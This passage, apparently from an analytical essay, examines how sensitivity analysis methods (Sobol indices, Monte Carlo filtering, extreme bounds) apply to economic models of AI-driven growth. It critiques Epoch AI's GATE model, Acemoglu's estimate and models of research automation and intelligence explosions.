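Variance-based methods measure importance by asking how much of the variation in a result comes from each input. They start from the same random samples. Let Y be the result, X the input of interest, V a variance and E an average. The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is:

first-order index = V[E(Y | X)] / V(Y)

E(Y | X) is the average result for a given value of X, with all the other inputs varying. The index is high if this average changes a lot as X changes. It equals the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X.

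The total index also counts interactions, in which the effect of X depends on other inputs:

total index = E[V(Y | all inputs except X)] / V(Y)

The total index for an input X measures the output variation one would expect to remain if every other input were known (*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, 2025). If it is higher than the first-order index, X interacts with at least one other input. Modellers typically use the first-order index to rank inputs, and the total index to find inputs unimportant enough to fix at a single value (*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, 2022).

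In the three-factor example with independent errors, all factors are equally important, but the indices depend on which result the modeller analyses:

| Result | First-order index of each factor | Total index of each factor |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of F | 33% | 33% |
| F | 32% | 35% |
| Whether F is above 1 | 12% | 66% |

The logarithm of F is a simple sum, so it has no interactions, and F itself has very few. But the variation in the direction of growth comes mostly from interactions. If one factor is 0.9, F could still be above 1, because the other two could easily make up for it. The three first-order indices together account for only about 36% of the variation in the direction, so an analyst who relied on them would miss most of what determines whether F is above 1.

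The difference matters more when an input affects the date but not the direction. Suppose the starting growth rate is also uncertain, with a median of 3% and a 95% range from about 1.1% to 8%. Technology doubles at some date whether growth accelerates or fades. With F at 1.73, lowering the starting rate from the top of its range to the bottom delays that date from about 7 years to 48. Lowering F from 1.73 to 0.77, with growth starting at 3%, delays it only from 18 years to 25.

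The starting growth rate accounts for about 87% of the variance in the logarithm of the doubling date but none of the variation in direction, because it does not appear in F. The three factors account for all of the variation in direction and the remaining 13% or so of the variance in the log date, roughly 4% each.

A modeller who analysed only the date might reasonably decide that the three factors mattered too little to keep varying. Fixing each at 1.2 would make F 1.73 in every run, and growth would seem certain to accelerate. This simplification, made to study the date, would remove all of the uncertainty about the direction. Saltelli and colleagues therefore advise focusing a sensitivity analysis on the one inference that the model is meant to support. For a qualitative conclusion, that means recording whether the conclusion holds in each run and analysing those results.

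Variance shares also depend on how much each input varies. Wabenga Yango finds that changes in life expectancy cause most of the volatility in the model economy, and that changes in AI matter mainly for returns on capital. The calculation gives both kinds of shock the same standard deviation, so Wabenga Yango cautions that the result describes how the model transmits shocks, not which shocks are larger in reality. In a model that responds in proportion to its shocks, doubling the standard deviation of the AI shocks would quadruple the variance they cause.

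These interpretations require independent inputs. If the errors in the three factors are perfectly correlated, knowing one factor reveals the other two, so every first-order index is 100% and every total index is 0%. By the usual rule for total indices, a modeller could then fix all three factors, even though nothing else affects the direction.

### Sorting runs by outcome

A simpler method, Monte Carlo filtering, splits the sampled runs into those where the conclusion holds and those where it doesn't, then compares their inputs. It needs no new runs and tests the conclusion directly. Tadepalli made the reverse comparison, sorting runs by how quickly AI labour per chip improved and then checking how often acceleration lasted.

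In the three-factor example with independent errors, growth fades in about 6% of runs. The typical value of each factor is 0.95 in those runs and 1.22 in the others. The starting growth rate has the same distribution in both groups, which confirms that it does not affect the direction.

The comparison also shows that most reversals come from three factors all falling somewhat below their best estimates. Fewer than one in six of the fading runs contain a factor below 0.69, the value at which one factor could reverse the conclusion with the others at their best estimates. Two factors both falling to 0.8 is rarer still, with a chance of roughly 1 in 700 in any run. A modeller who looked only for a single large error would therefore underestimate the risk.

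Sorting works less well when reversals are rare. If the conclusion failed in one run in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one failure, far too few for a comparison. Comparing averages can also miss a pattern. If growth faded only when two inputs were both high or both low, each input could have the same average in the two groups, and the modeller would have to look at the inputs in pairs.

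### Leamer's extreme bounds

Sampling and variance decomposition both need probability distributions. Edward Leamer's extreme bounds analysis needs only a set of credible assumptions, and it gives the lowest and highest results they allow. He developed it for statistical studies, where researchers have to decide which variables to control for. They estimate the effect of interest using many combinations of these variables and report the range of estimates.

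Leamer was responding to disputes such as the one over Isaac Ehrlich's 1975 claim that capital punishment deters murder. Other economists published a series of papers showing how the result depended on the choice of variables and observations. Leamer thought such checks should be organised from the start because "a fragile inference is not worth taking seriously" (quoted in *ExtremeBounds*). He called a conclusion sturdy only if the set of assumptions was wide enough to be credible and the range of results was narrow enough to be useful.

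A qualitative conclusion can pass this test even when a predicted date fails it. Suppose all credible values of the three factors lie between 1.05 and 1.35. F is then between 1.16 and 2.46, so growth accelerates for every combination, even though the singularity could be from 23 to 211 years away. If the credible range is instead 0.8 to 1.2, the direction is fragile, because F could be from 0.51 to 1.73, a range that includes 1.

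The bounds do not reflect how likely the extremes are. With the normal distributions used earlier, the chance that all three factors are 0.8 or lower is about 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent, and about 1 in 50 if they are perfectly correlated. Leamer's method gives the same lower bound in both cases. It is therefore more useful for checking whether any credible assumption reverses a conclusion than for deciding how much to worry about such a reversal.

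Other economists doubted that the method added anything. In *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker showed that one could calculate the extreme bounds from a standard test of whether the extra variables belong in the analysis. They also argued that choosing which variables to vary was as arbitrary as the selective reporting Leamer wanted to prevent. Defenders of the research on deterrence later complained that extreme bounds would make even basic results about demand and production look fragile.

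The objection about arbitrary choices applies equally to economic models of AI. Two modellers can use the same equation and method, yet one will call the direction sturdy because she lets each factor fall only to 1.05, and the other will call it fragile because he allows 0.8. They can settle the disagreement only with evidence about the factors.

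## What the tests of the GATE model support

Potlogea and Ho tested whether GATE's main conclusion, that automation speeds up growth, holds under more pessimistic assumptions. They changed three assumptions together, which can reveal reversals that changing one at a time would miss. Growth still accelerated. How strongly this supports the conclusion depends on the assumptions they did not change.

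### How GATE turns investment into growth

GATE has three modules. The first turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, and both become more expensive when they are scaled up faster. In the technical paper, *GATE*, research spending has an exponent of 0.14, so doubling the pace of software progress takes about 140 times as much spending (2^(1/0.14) ≈ 141). With the default settings, doubling the world's stock of chips within a year costs ten times the ordinary price of those chips.

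The second module turns effective compute into automation. By default, AI can initially do 10% of all tasks. The share begins to rise when the effective compute behind the most capable AI system reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ operations. Every tenfold increase then adds about 15 percentage points, and at about 3 × 10³⁶ operations AI can do every task. Computing power also limits how many digital workers the economy can run. Each digital worker needs a billion times as much computing power for the hardest task as for the easiest.

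The third module calculates output:

output = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

T is the labour composite described in the section on bottlenecks, with ρ = −0.65. K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and A is the level of all other technology. Automation raises output by raising T.

A social planner, an imaginary single decision-maker, divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research. The planner also divides computing power between training new AI systems and running existing ones. The aim is to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. In the default runs, the planner knows exactly how much computing power each further step of automation will take.

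Besides ρ, the parameters that matter most are the two that set the speed of automation. The first is how much computing power full automation requires, and the second is how far below that level AI starts to take over more tasks. The first is very uncertain, and users can set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations.

### Why growth levels off after full automation

In GATE, growth speeds up as automation spreads because digital workers, unlike people, can multiply as fast as the economy can pay for them. But the model keeps A constant, so AI never improves technology outside its own chips and algorithms. Once AI can do every task, doubling computing power and capital doubles output, and growth settles at a roughly steady rate. GATE can therefore show a large acceleration during automation but can't support a claim about sustained acceleration.

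The technical paper acknowledges that holding A constant may make the results too conservative. Letting AI improve other technologies would often lead to a singularity, with infinite consumption that the planner's calculation can't easily handle.

The steady rate is a magnitude, and it need not be explosive. With the planner's default preferences, the standard rule for long-run growth in income per person is:

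growth = (return on investment − 5%) / 1.45

The 5% is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and 1.45 measures how much people dislike consuming less now to have more later. Growth of 30% a year requires a return on investment of almost 49% a year. If the return settled at 20%, growth would be about 10%, even with every task automated.

### The default results and stronger bottlenecks

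In the default results that Potlogea and Ho report, growth exceeds 20% a year at 30% automation and 30% a year at 50–70% automation. These automation percentages count the tasks that AI can do, whether or not it actually does them.

The 20% growth rate depends on automation continuing. Automating 30% of tasks can raise the labour composite to at most 2.5 times its all-human level, by the ceiling formula from the section on bottlenecks. Output could then rise to at most 1.8 times its original level before the economy adds more capital. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in a little over three years.

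Potlogea and Ho write that much stronger bottlenecks typically fail to prevent the surge, and they refer readers to an appendix of the technical paper for the calculation. That appendix explains why the default for ρ is −0.65 and why users can set it anywhere from −5 to −0.2. It gives no growth rates for other values, so it doesn't support the claim. The ceiling formula gives a rough idea of what is at stake. This table shows the highest possible output, as a multiple of its level when people do every task, if workers move freely and capital stays fixed:

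| ρ | 30% automated | 50% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 45 |
| −2.33 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| −5 (GATE's most pessimistic value) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 |

Stronger bottlenecks postpone most of the gain until automation is nearly complete. At full automation the ceiling disappears for every value of ρ, because no human tasks remain.

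The default is also at the optimistic end of the evidence. Epoch AI started from estimates of how well capital substitutes for labour, which put σ between 0.45 and 0.87, and set the default roughly in the middle of the corresponding range of ρ. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits and use a σ of 0.3.

Runs with strong bottlenecks need extra checking for numerical errors. GATE's program starts with a guess for five of the planner's choices in each of about 160 years, then repeatedly adjusts these roughly 800 numbers to make people better off. The program may stop at a plan that no small change can improve, even though a very different plan would be better. According to the technical paper, the calculation can also become unstable if ρ is too far below zero or too close to it.

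The program checks its plan in two ways. It compares the plan with the best plan of a much simpler kind, and it repeats the calculation with a different measure of well-being at very high levels of consumption. Either check can expose a bad plan, but passing both doesn't prove that the plan is the best. The paper's appendix still contains a drafting note suggesting that someone describe anything the program does to avoid getting stuck.

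### Three added frictions

Potlogea and Ho considered the default growth rates implausibly high, so they looked for forces that might slow growth. GATE has optional settings for three of them.

The first is the R&D wedge, ξ (xi), which accounts for a company capturing only part of the benefit of its research. The planner underrates research because its version of the equations for technical progress divides research spending by ξ. Potlogea and Ho set ξ to 10, but the divided spending is raised to the power of 0.14, so the planner still expects 72% of the true effect on progress (10^−0.14 ≈ 0.72).

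Elsewhere, the technical paper describes the planner as underestimating the returns by the full factor of ξ, which would be a much harsher test. The published description doesn't make clear which version the program uses. In both versions, the wedge changes only the planner's expectations, and the research the planner funds is as productive as before.

To model investor uncertainty, Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it reaching 100%. The planner then chooses the investments with the best average result across the two cases. This reduces early investment, because chips are worth much less if automation stops. The uncertainty ends once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, because the planner then knows that full automation is coming and invests accordingly.

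The third friction prevents workers from changing tasks. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks and ease the bottleneck there. Without reallocation, the number of people on each task changes only with the population. At 40% automation, the friction lowers the ceiling on the labour composite from 3.7 to 2.2 times its all-human level. The assumption is deliberately extreme, since many displaced workers would find other work.

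With all three frictions, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which Potlogea and Ho compare to the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive, but only around the point of full automation. The frictions therefore greatly change the size and timing of the surge, but not its direction.

This is good evidence that growth can accelerate despite underinvestment and immobile workers. However, Potlogea and Ho report only one combination of settings, with ρ still at −0.65. If digital workers are already abundant on the automated tasks and people can't move, growth from further automation is proportional to 1/|ρ| at a given pace of automation. Changing ρ from −0.65 to Jones and Tonetti's −2.33 would then reduce 12% growth to about 3%, close to the recent world average.

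That is a rough estimate, and a full run of the model could give a different figure. But it suggests that strong bottlenecks and immobile workers could together remove most of the acceleration at 40% automation, though perhaps neither would alone. The claim about growth near full automation is much less sensitive to ρ.

### The assumption that every run shares

In every version that Potlogea and Ho tested, AI eventually becomes able to do every task. Users can adjust the uncertainty setting to make the planner believe that automation might stop early, but the true path always continues to 100%. Epoch AI kept this assumption because it was mainly interested in the transition to AGI, according to the technical paper.

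If automation stopped at 30%, the surge would end, for the reasons given in the section on bottlenecks. Since A is constant, long-run growth would then fall to the rate of population growth, which is 0.25% a year by default. That figure is too low as a forecast, because other technology would probably keep improving, but it shows that the high growth in GATE's later years depends on automation continuing.

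Potlogea and Ho conclude that confident scepticism about explosive growth is hard to justify, such as seeing less than a 1% chance of growth above 30% a year by the end of the century. Their tests count against sceptics who accept that AI will do every task but expect underinvestment or immobile workers to keep growth normal. The tests don't count against sceptics who think AI will never do some essential tasks, because none of them includes that possibility.

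### A failed prediction about investment

Most of GATE's predictions concern an economy that doesn't exist yet, but anyone could check its prediction of AI investment in 2025. According to Potlogea and Ho, the model's planner would invest $25 trillion that year, about 24% of world output. The launch post, *GATE*, gives 20%, or nearly $20 trillion. The model's starting values put actual spending on chips, chip research and AI software research at about $0.3 trillion a year, so $25 trillion would be roughly 80 times as much.

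Adding frictions doesn't bring GATE's initial investment close to actual spending. The R&D wedge barely changes it. Adding investor uncertainty as well lowers it to about 15% of world output, which is still more than 50 times actual spending.

Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Automating all work would be enormously valuable, since people currently earn about $50 trillion a year. A planner's choice describes what would be best for society, so low actual investment doesn't prove that choice wrong. But GATE also uses the choice to predict how quickly the economy will build up computing power, and that prediction failed badly. Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks a planner is a reasonable starting point but points out that the planner's solution isn't a substitute for what a market would do.

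Lower investment alone would mainly delay the acceleration in economic growth. If the effective compute behind the most capable AI system grew tenfold every two years, the pace used in the technical paper based on recent trends, the default automation curve would keep the share of tasks automated at 10% until about the end of 2029. The share would then reach 30% in 2032 and 100% in 2041. Economic growth would not reach 23% in 2027, but it would still speed up as automation spread.

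Whether the failure also undermines the mechanism depends on why people invest so much less than the model's planner. If investors hold back because they would keep only a small part of the gains, computing power grows more slowly but automation has the same effects. Other reasons Potlogea and Ho mention are expected regulation or taxes, and people's tendency to assume that things will stay as they are.

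According to the launch post, the unrealistic investment comes partly from GATE's assumption that AI can replace workers without extra equipment such as robots. If this is the main cause, more computing power would automate fewer tasks than GATE's automation curve implies, and the growth results would also be wrong because they depend on that curve. Potlogea and Ho say it is hard to identify the main cause. The unrealistic investment therefore discredits GATE's near-term numbers, but it is unclear whether it also undermines the direction of the results.

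### Critics on both sides

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss GATE in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell points out that growth would have to average 23% across the whole economy, including mining by hand and low-skilled cleaning.

Benzell and Fradkin also criticise the model's structure. GATE uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, and Benzell doubts that anyone could estimate it even for one pair, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Some tasks also matter much less than others. Fradkin gives the example of the podcast's transcript, which software now produces. Without the software, the hosts would probably not have a transcript.

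Benzell also objects that the automation curve has little justification, and says he doesn't know where the initial 10% comes from. The technical paper gives two reasons for the 10%. GATE's equations imply that level of automation when computing accounts for about 0.1% of world output, as it did by the 2000s, and the figure agrees with an estimate of how much automation changed the mix of tasks between 1987 and 2017. The shape of the curve has weaker support. Changing how fast the curve rises would mainly change the dates, but a curve that flattens out before 100% could end the acceleration.

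Other critics think GATE leaves out the main obstacles to growth. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* expresses concern that it ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions. A commenter on the post argues that its structure rules out the Baumol effects that growth economists emphasise. In these effects, some products become cheap and people spend a growing share of their income on others that remain expensive to produce, which slows overall growth. GATE includes a version of this for labour tasks but has only one final product. The technical paper acknowledges that adding products that are harder to automate could worsen the bottlenecks.

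Potlogea and Ho list further omissions, including the time new technology takes to spread and the market power of AI companies, which might limit the number of digital workers. They also report the opposite criticism, that GATE understates how quickly AI could improve its own software. In GATE, software could become hundreds of times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year.

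Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence. Errors in opposite directions could partly cancel in a predicted growth rate, but nobody has measured them, so there's no reason to expect them to be equally large. They are even less likely to cancel when the question is whether growth accelerates, because faster software progress can't make up for an essential task that AI never learns to do.

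Potlogea and Ho also worry that adding more and more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to produce the result they wanted, so they left the three frictions out of the default settings. The concern is reasonable if modellers choose frictions by looking at the resulting growth rate. But leaving out a real bottleneck also affects the result, and the default growth rates were implausible without the three frictions.

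Modellers can avoid this problem by using other evidence to set the frictions before they look at growth. For example, they could adjust the planner's beliefs and incentives until investment in 2025 matched actual spending. Potlogea and Ho's settings don't meet this standard. Their 12% growth rate probably comes from a simulated economy that invests dozens of times more in AI than the real one did.

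## When a change of structure reverses the conclusion

Every run of GATE assumes that AI eventually does every task, so trying a thousand values of ρ can't test that assumption. Similarly, comparing a model's runs can't reveal an error in an equation they all share, because the error affects every run.

Whether something counts as a parameter or as structure depends on how the modeller writes the equations. In the growth equation derived earlier, F is a parameter, so growth can fade or accelerate. If the modeller replaced F with 0.5, growth would fade in every run, however widely the other numbers varied. Leaving out a feedback loop has the same effect as fixing its strength at zero.

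### A formula that can't produce acceleration

A much-discussed sceptical estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of output:

productivity gain = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving

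For example, if a task accounts for 2% of output and AI makes it 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%.

Acemoglu starts from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggest that AI saves about 27% of the labour costs of such tasks, or 14.4% of their total costs. The gain over ten years is therefore 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He lowers the ten-year figure to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn.

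More optimistic inputs would make the result many times larger. If AI affected every task and halved its cost, the formula would give a gain of 50%, or about 4 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade. Hulten's theorem is unreliable for changes this large, however. After that decade, growth would return to its old rate, because nothing in the formula links higher productivity to faster improvement in AI. A Monte Carlo analysis of this formula's inputs would therefore never find sustained acceleration, even with a million runs.

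A crude extension of Acemoglu's formula lets the gain feed back through research, so that each increase of 1 causes a further increase of k, as in the earlier example. His 0.66% then becomes 1.3% if k is 0.5 and 6.6% if k is 0.9, and it grows without limit if k is 1 or more. The original formula sets k to 0, and his data on tasks and costs contain no information about whether that is right.

The blog post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its effect on research in a single sentence. According to the post, even a fairly mild change, such as more fields using deep learning in research, could double productivity growth. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, doubling that for ten years would add about 10% to its level, more than 15 times the gain Acemoglu estimates.

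Trammell and Korinek say economists have concentrated on production because they understand it better than research, and because automation in the past mostly affected low-skilled work. That pattern may not hold for AI. Trammell and Korinek cite a study of 11 groups of occupations in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models.

Acemoglu states his main condition, that AI's effects come from cost savings and productivity improvements on individual tasks. His estimate is a reasonable starting point for those effects, but it is not evidence against a feedback loop that his formula excludes.

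More generally, if no allowed parameter value could reverse a result, the result follows from the model's assumptions, and a sensitivity analysis adds no evidence for it. The assumptions may still be sound. For example, the sales tax discussed earlier has the same direction of effect for any positive slopes, and economists have good evidence from real markets that the slopes are positive. Anyone who uses Acemoglu's formula to rule out acceleration needs similar evidence that AI won't speed up research.

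### Equations with no human workers

A change of structure can also reverse the conclusions of optimistic models. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. The models differ in several ways, including whether doubling all inputs doubles or more than doubles output, and whether investments take time to pay off.

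In one of these models, machines do all the work:

output = A × K^β

Here A is technology and K is capital, including computers that run AI workers. Growth accelerates if β plus the return to research is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the return to research in the US economy, so β has to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. They consider this likely because doubling the number of machines could double output, which would make β equal to 1.

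This model therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration, because a β of 0.6 would prevent it. But no value of β can represent a task that only people can do, since human labour doesn't appear in the equation. Varying β can test whether growth accelerates after full automation, but not how the economy grows if automation stops at 95%.

In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, technology is constant and growth comes entirely from building more AI workers and other capital. They calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs about $15,000 and the economy saves at least 20% of its output. If an AI worker costs about $150,000, the same equations give growth of about 6% before subtracting wear and tear on the machines. Whether growth exceeds 30% therefore depends on values such as the cost of an AI worker, while the replacement of human workers again follows from the model's structure.

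Erdil and Besiroglu use judgement, outside the equations, to account for the missing possibility. They consider nine objections, including regulation and slow automation, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also warn that this prediction extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. GATE assumes full automation, so its users also need to judge outside the model how likely that is.

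### Algorithms that need more computing power

Two model structures can also fit the same history but give opposite predictions. Cunningham and colleagues describe an example involving how better algorithms and more computing power combine.

Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They measure how much AI capability has grown, subtract the part that extra computing power explains, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure total factor productivity in the same way. For AI, the usual assumption is that capability, C, equals algorithmic quality, A, times the computing power used for training, T:

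C = A × T

Cunningham and colleagues contrast this product formula with a capped formula, in which an algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to make use of it:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller. Suppose computing power stays at 100 while algorithms improve:

| A | C with the product formula | C with the capped formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
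| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

As long as A is no higher than T, measurements of capability can't distinguish the formulas. Once A exceeds T, the capped formula gives a constant capability of T², so a 1% improvement in algorithms doesn't raise capability. The core feedback loop through AI then disappears, and F falls to the strength of the direct loop.

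A researcher who used the product formula could also misinterpret past progress. Suppose that algorithms have always been ahead of computing power, so that the capped formula gives C = T². If computing power rises fourfold in a year, capability rises 16-fold. The researcher would attribute a fourfold gain to better algorithms and expect that gain to continue if companies stopped adding chips, when in fact progress would stop.

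Experiments show that some algorithmic improvements depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a fairly easy target for accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers estimated its advantage at about 77-fold for the amount of computing power typical of 2017.

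Cunningham and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence against the product formula. They also cite an estimate from the same research that algorithmic efficiency in the main stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year for small systems and 2.5-fold a year for the largest ones. Over five years, those rates compound to improvements of about eightfold and 98-fold.

The evidence also doesn't establish the capped formula, which Cunningham and colleagues present as an extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues found that other changes, including a better method for adjusting a model during training, helped about equally at every scale. If small systems have improved 1.5-fold a year, algorithms can still progress without more computing power per system, though more slowly.

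Cunningham and colleagues think that rapid self-improvement may still be possible with a fixed number of chips. Their reason is that companies may have developed algorithms that suit large systems because they expected to build them. Companies had little reason to look for designs that needed far more chips than anyone had, and couldn't have tested them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

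The historical record can't settle this. Computing power for training has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, so there has been no long period in which leading companies had to improve AI without more of it. The uncertainty also affects the 15% threshold for research productivity reported earlier, which assumes that better algorithms and more computing power raise capability equally. If algorithms raised capability only half as much, the threshold would be about 31%.

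### More researchers than a field can use

The second example comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Eth and Davidson (2025) wrote for Forethought. They argue that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. The ratio of these two rates, the return to research, would then be above 1, so AI progress would accelerate once AI did all the research.

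For language models, they estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between two figures. One study found that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halved about every eight months (95% range: 5 to 14 months), but it left out improvements made after the main training. The other figure is for the cost of running a model of a given quality, which halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that fall came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

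For research effort, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If staff numbers are a fair measure, the return to research would be:

| Time for software efficiency to double | Staff double every year | Staff triple every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 14 months | 0.86 | 0.54 |

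Uncertainty about the parameters therefore makes the direction uncertain. Even if everyone agreed on a return of 1.5, the inference would still depend on the structural assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can at least double its output, because the new ones can repeat what the old ones do. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

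Standard models allow for some duplicated work, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, installing and testing improvements. With an accurate simulator of the production line, engineers could test many ideas at once, and the factory could make use of more of them.

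Trammell calls tools for coordinating researchers "parallelization technology" and assumes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools. As with the capped formula for capability, a limit that didn't matter in the past could start to matter later. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two. If so, we can learn little from historical growth rates about what happens when AI researchers multiply much faster than people ever could.

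A simplified version shows how this changes the condition for acceleration. Suppose that the direct loop has a strength of 0.67 and that 1% more useful research effort speeds up discovery by 0.5%, so the return to research is 1.5. AI does all the research, and 1% better algorithms provide 1% more AI researchers. Let q be the percentage by which the same improvement raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If q is below 1, coordination becomes the limit, and F = 0.67 + 0.5 × q. With growth starting at 100% a year and that limit already in force, the results are:

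| q | F | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.17 | Accelerates, with a singularity after 6 years |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | Accelerates, with a singularity after 15 years |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | Holds steady |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | Fades |

All four rows have the same return to research. The evidence that Eth and Davidson use is still somewhat useful, because acceleration in this model requires a return above 1 whatever the value of q. But a return above 1 is no longer sufficient for acceleration.

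Eth and Davidson had already considered part of this problem. They name two major obstacles to an explosion: a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new AI system can take months. They answer that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. In the simplified version above, that would raise q, but whether by enough is an empirical question. More efficient training alone also wouldn't solve the problem of coordinating a million researchers.

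Trammell also gives reasons why AI could do better than a growing human workforce. Copies of an AI system can share code and results without years of education, which could cause a large one-off jump in the number that can work together. Each copy could also become a better researcher, which would help even if the number of copies stayed the same. Developers might eventually make the copies think in more varied ways than a human team does, although at present the copies have very similar biases. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks historical growth rates are not enough to predict it or its date.

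He suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related METR test in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found some improvements cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. This suggests that spending more on current agents soon brings low returns. But the test was a single run, and it can't show whether progress levelled off because of poor coordination or because there were no further ideas the agent could find.

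### Which conclusions survive a change of model

Trammell and Korinek compare many growth models in a common framework, so their survey shows which conclusions depend on a particular structure. For an economy that automates production, four of their cases give these long-run results:

| Structure | Growth rate | Workers' share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people | Keeps rising | Falls towards zero | Rise ever faster |
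| Machines are perfect substitutes for people | Keeps rising | Falls towards zero | Stagnate |
| Close substitutes, with limited land | Higher but steady | Falls towards zero | Could rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with limited land | Higher but steady | Falls towards zero | Fall towards zero |

Growth rises in every row because machines can build more machines, so growth no longer depends on a growing population. Sustained acceleration is less robust. In the rows with limited land, each extra machine has less land to work with, so growth becomes steady instead of accelerating.

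The steady rate can still be very high. In Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological improvement divided by the share of income that doesn't go to capital. Before automation, capital receives about a third of income, so technology improving by 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. If machines replace all workers and land receives 5% of income, the same rate of improvement gives growth of 20%. In a model without land, growth would keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate, but it would rise greatly in both models.

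A stricter resource limit could eventually reverse even that result. If the economy needed a natural resource that machines couldn't replace, growth would eventually depend on technology for using that resource more efficiently. Growth could then slow even if all production and research were automated. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away, since natural resources receive less than 5% of income and the share isn't clearly rising. They expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before then.

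Wages vary much more between models. When machines are imperfect substitutes for people, people benefit from working alongside an enormous number of them. But better robots can draw investment away from the equipment that human workers use. In one of the survey's models, when equipment receives a third of the income in the sector that still employs people, wages rise only if technology in that sector improves more than half as fast as robots do. Testing a range of values for one substitution parameter is therefore not enough to support a conclusion about wages.

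Automating research alone gives the widest variety of results:

- If the feedback from technology to research is weak, growth rises modestly, and only if the population keeps growing.
- If the feedback is strong, the model reaches a singularity.
- If there is a fixed limit on how fast parallel research can go, growth rises at most to that limit.
- If companies do research to earn temporary profits, growth could rise, stay the same or fall.

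The possible fall in growth comes from a model in which each innovation requires two stages of research. A company earns profits from one stage only until someone completes the next. If AI speeds up just one of the stages, profits from the other end sooner, and companies invest so much less in it that growth slows overall. A standard model couldn't produce this result with any value for the return to research, because its equations don't include companies' incentives.

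The claim that automating production raises growth therefore has much broader support than the claim that automating research alone raises growth. However, every row of the table assumes that machines can replace people across production, so the comparison doesn't show that AI will reach that point.

### What climate economics found

Climate economics also relies on large models and uncertain forecasts, and economists there have measured the effects of parameters and structure side by side. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compares six models that link the economy to the climate. One has only 25 main equations, while another includes a detailed simulation of the atmosphere and oceans.

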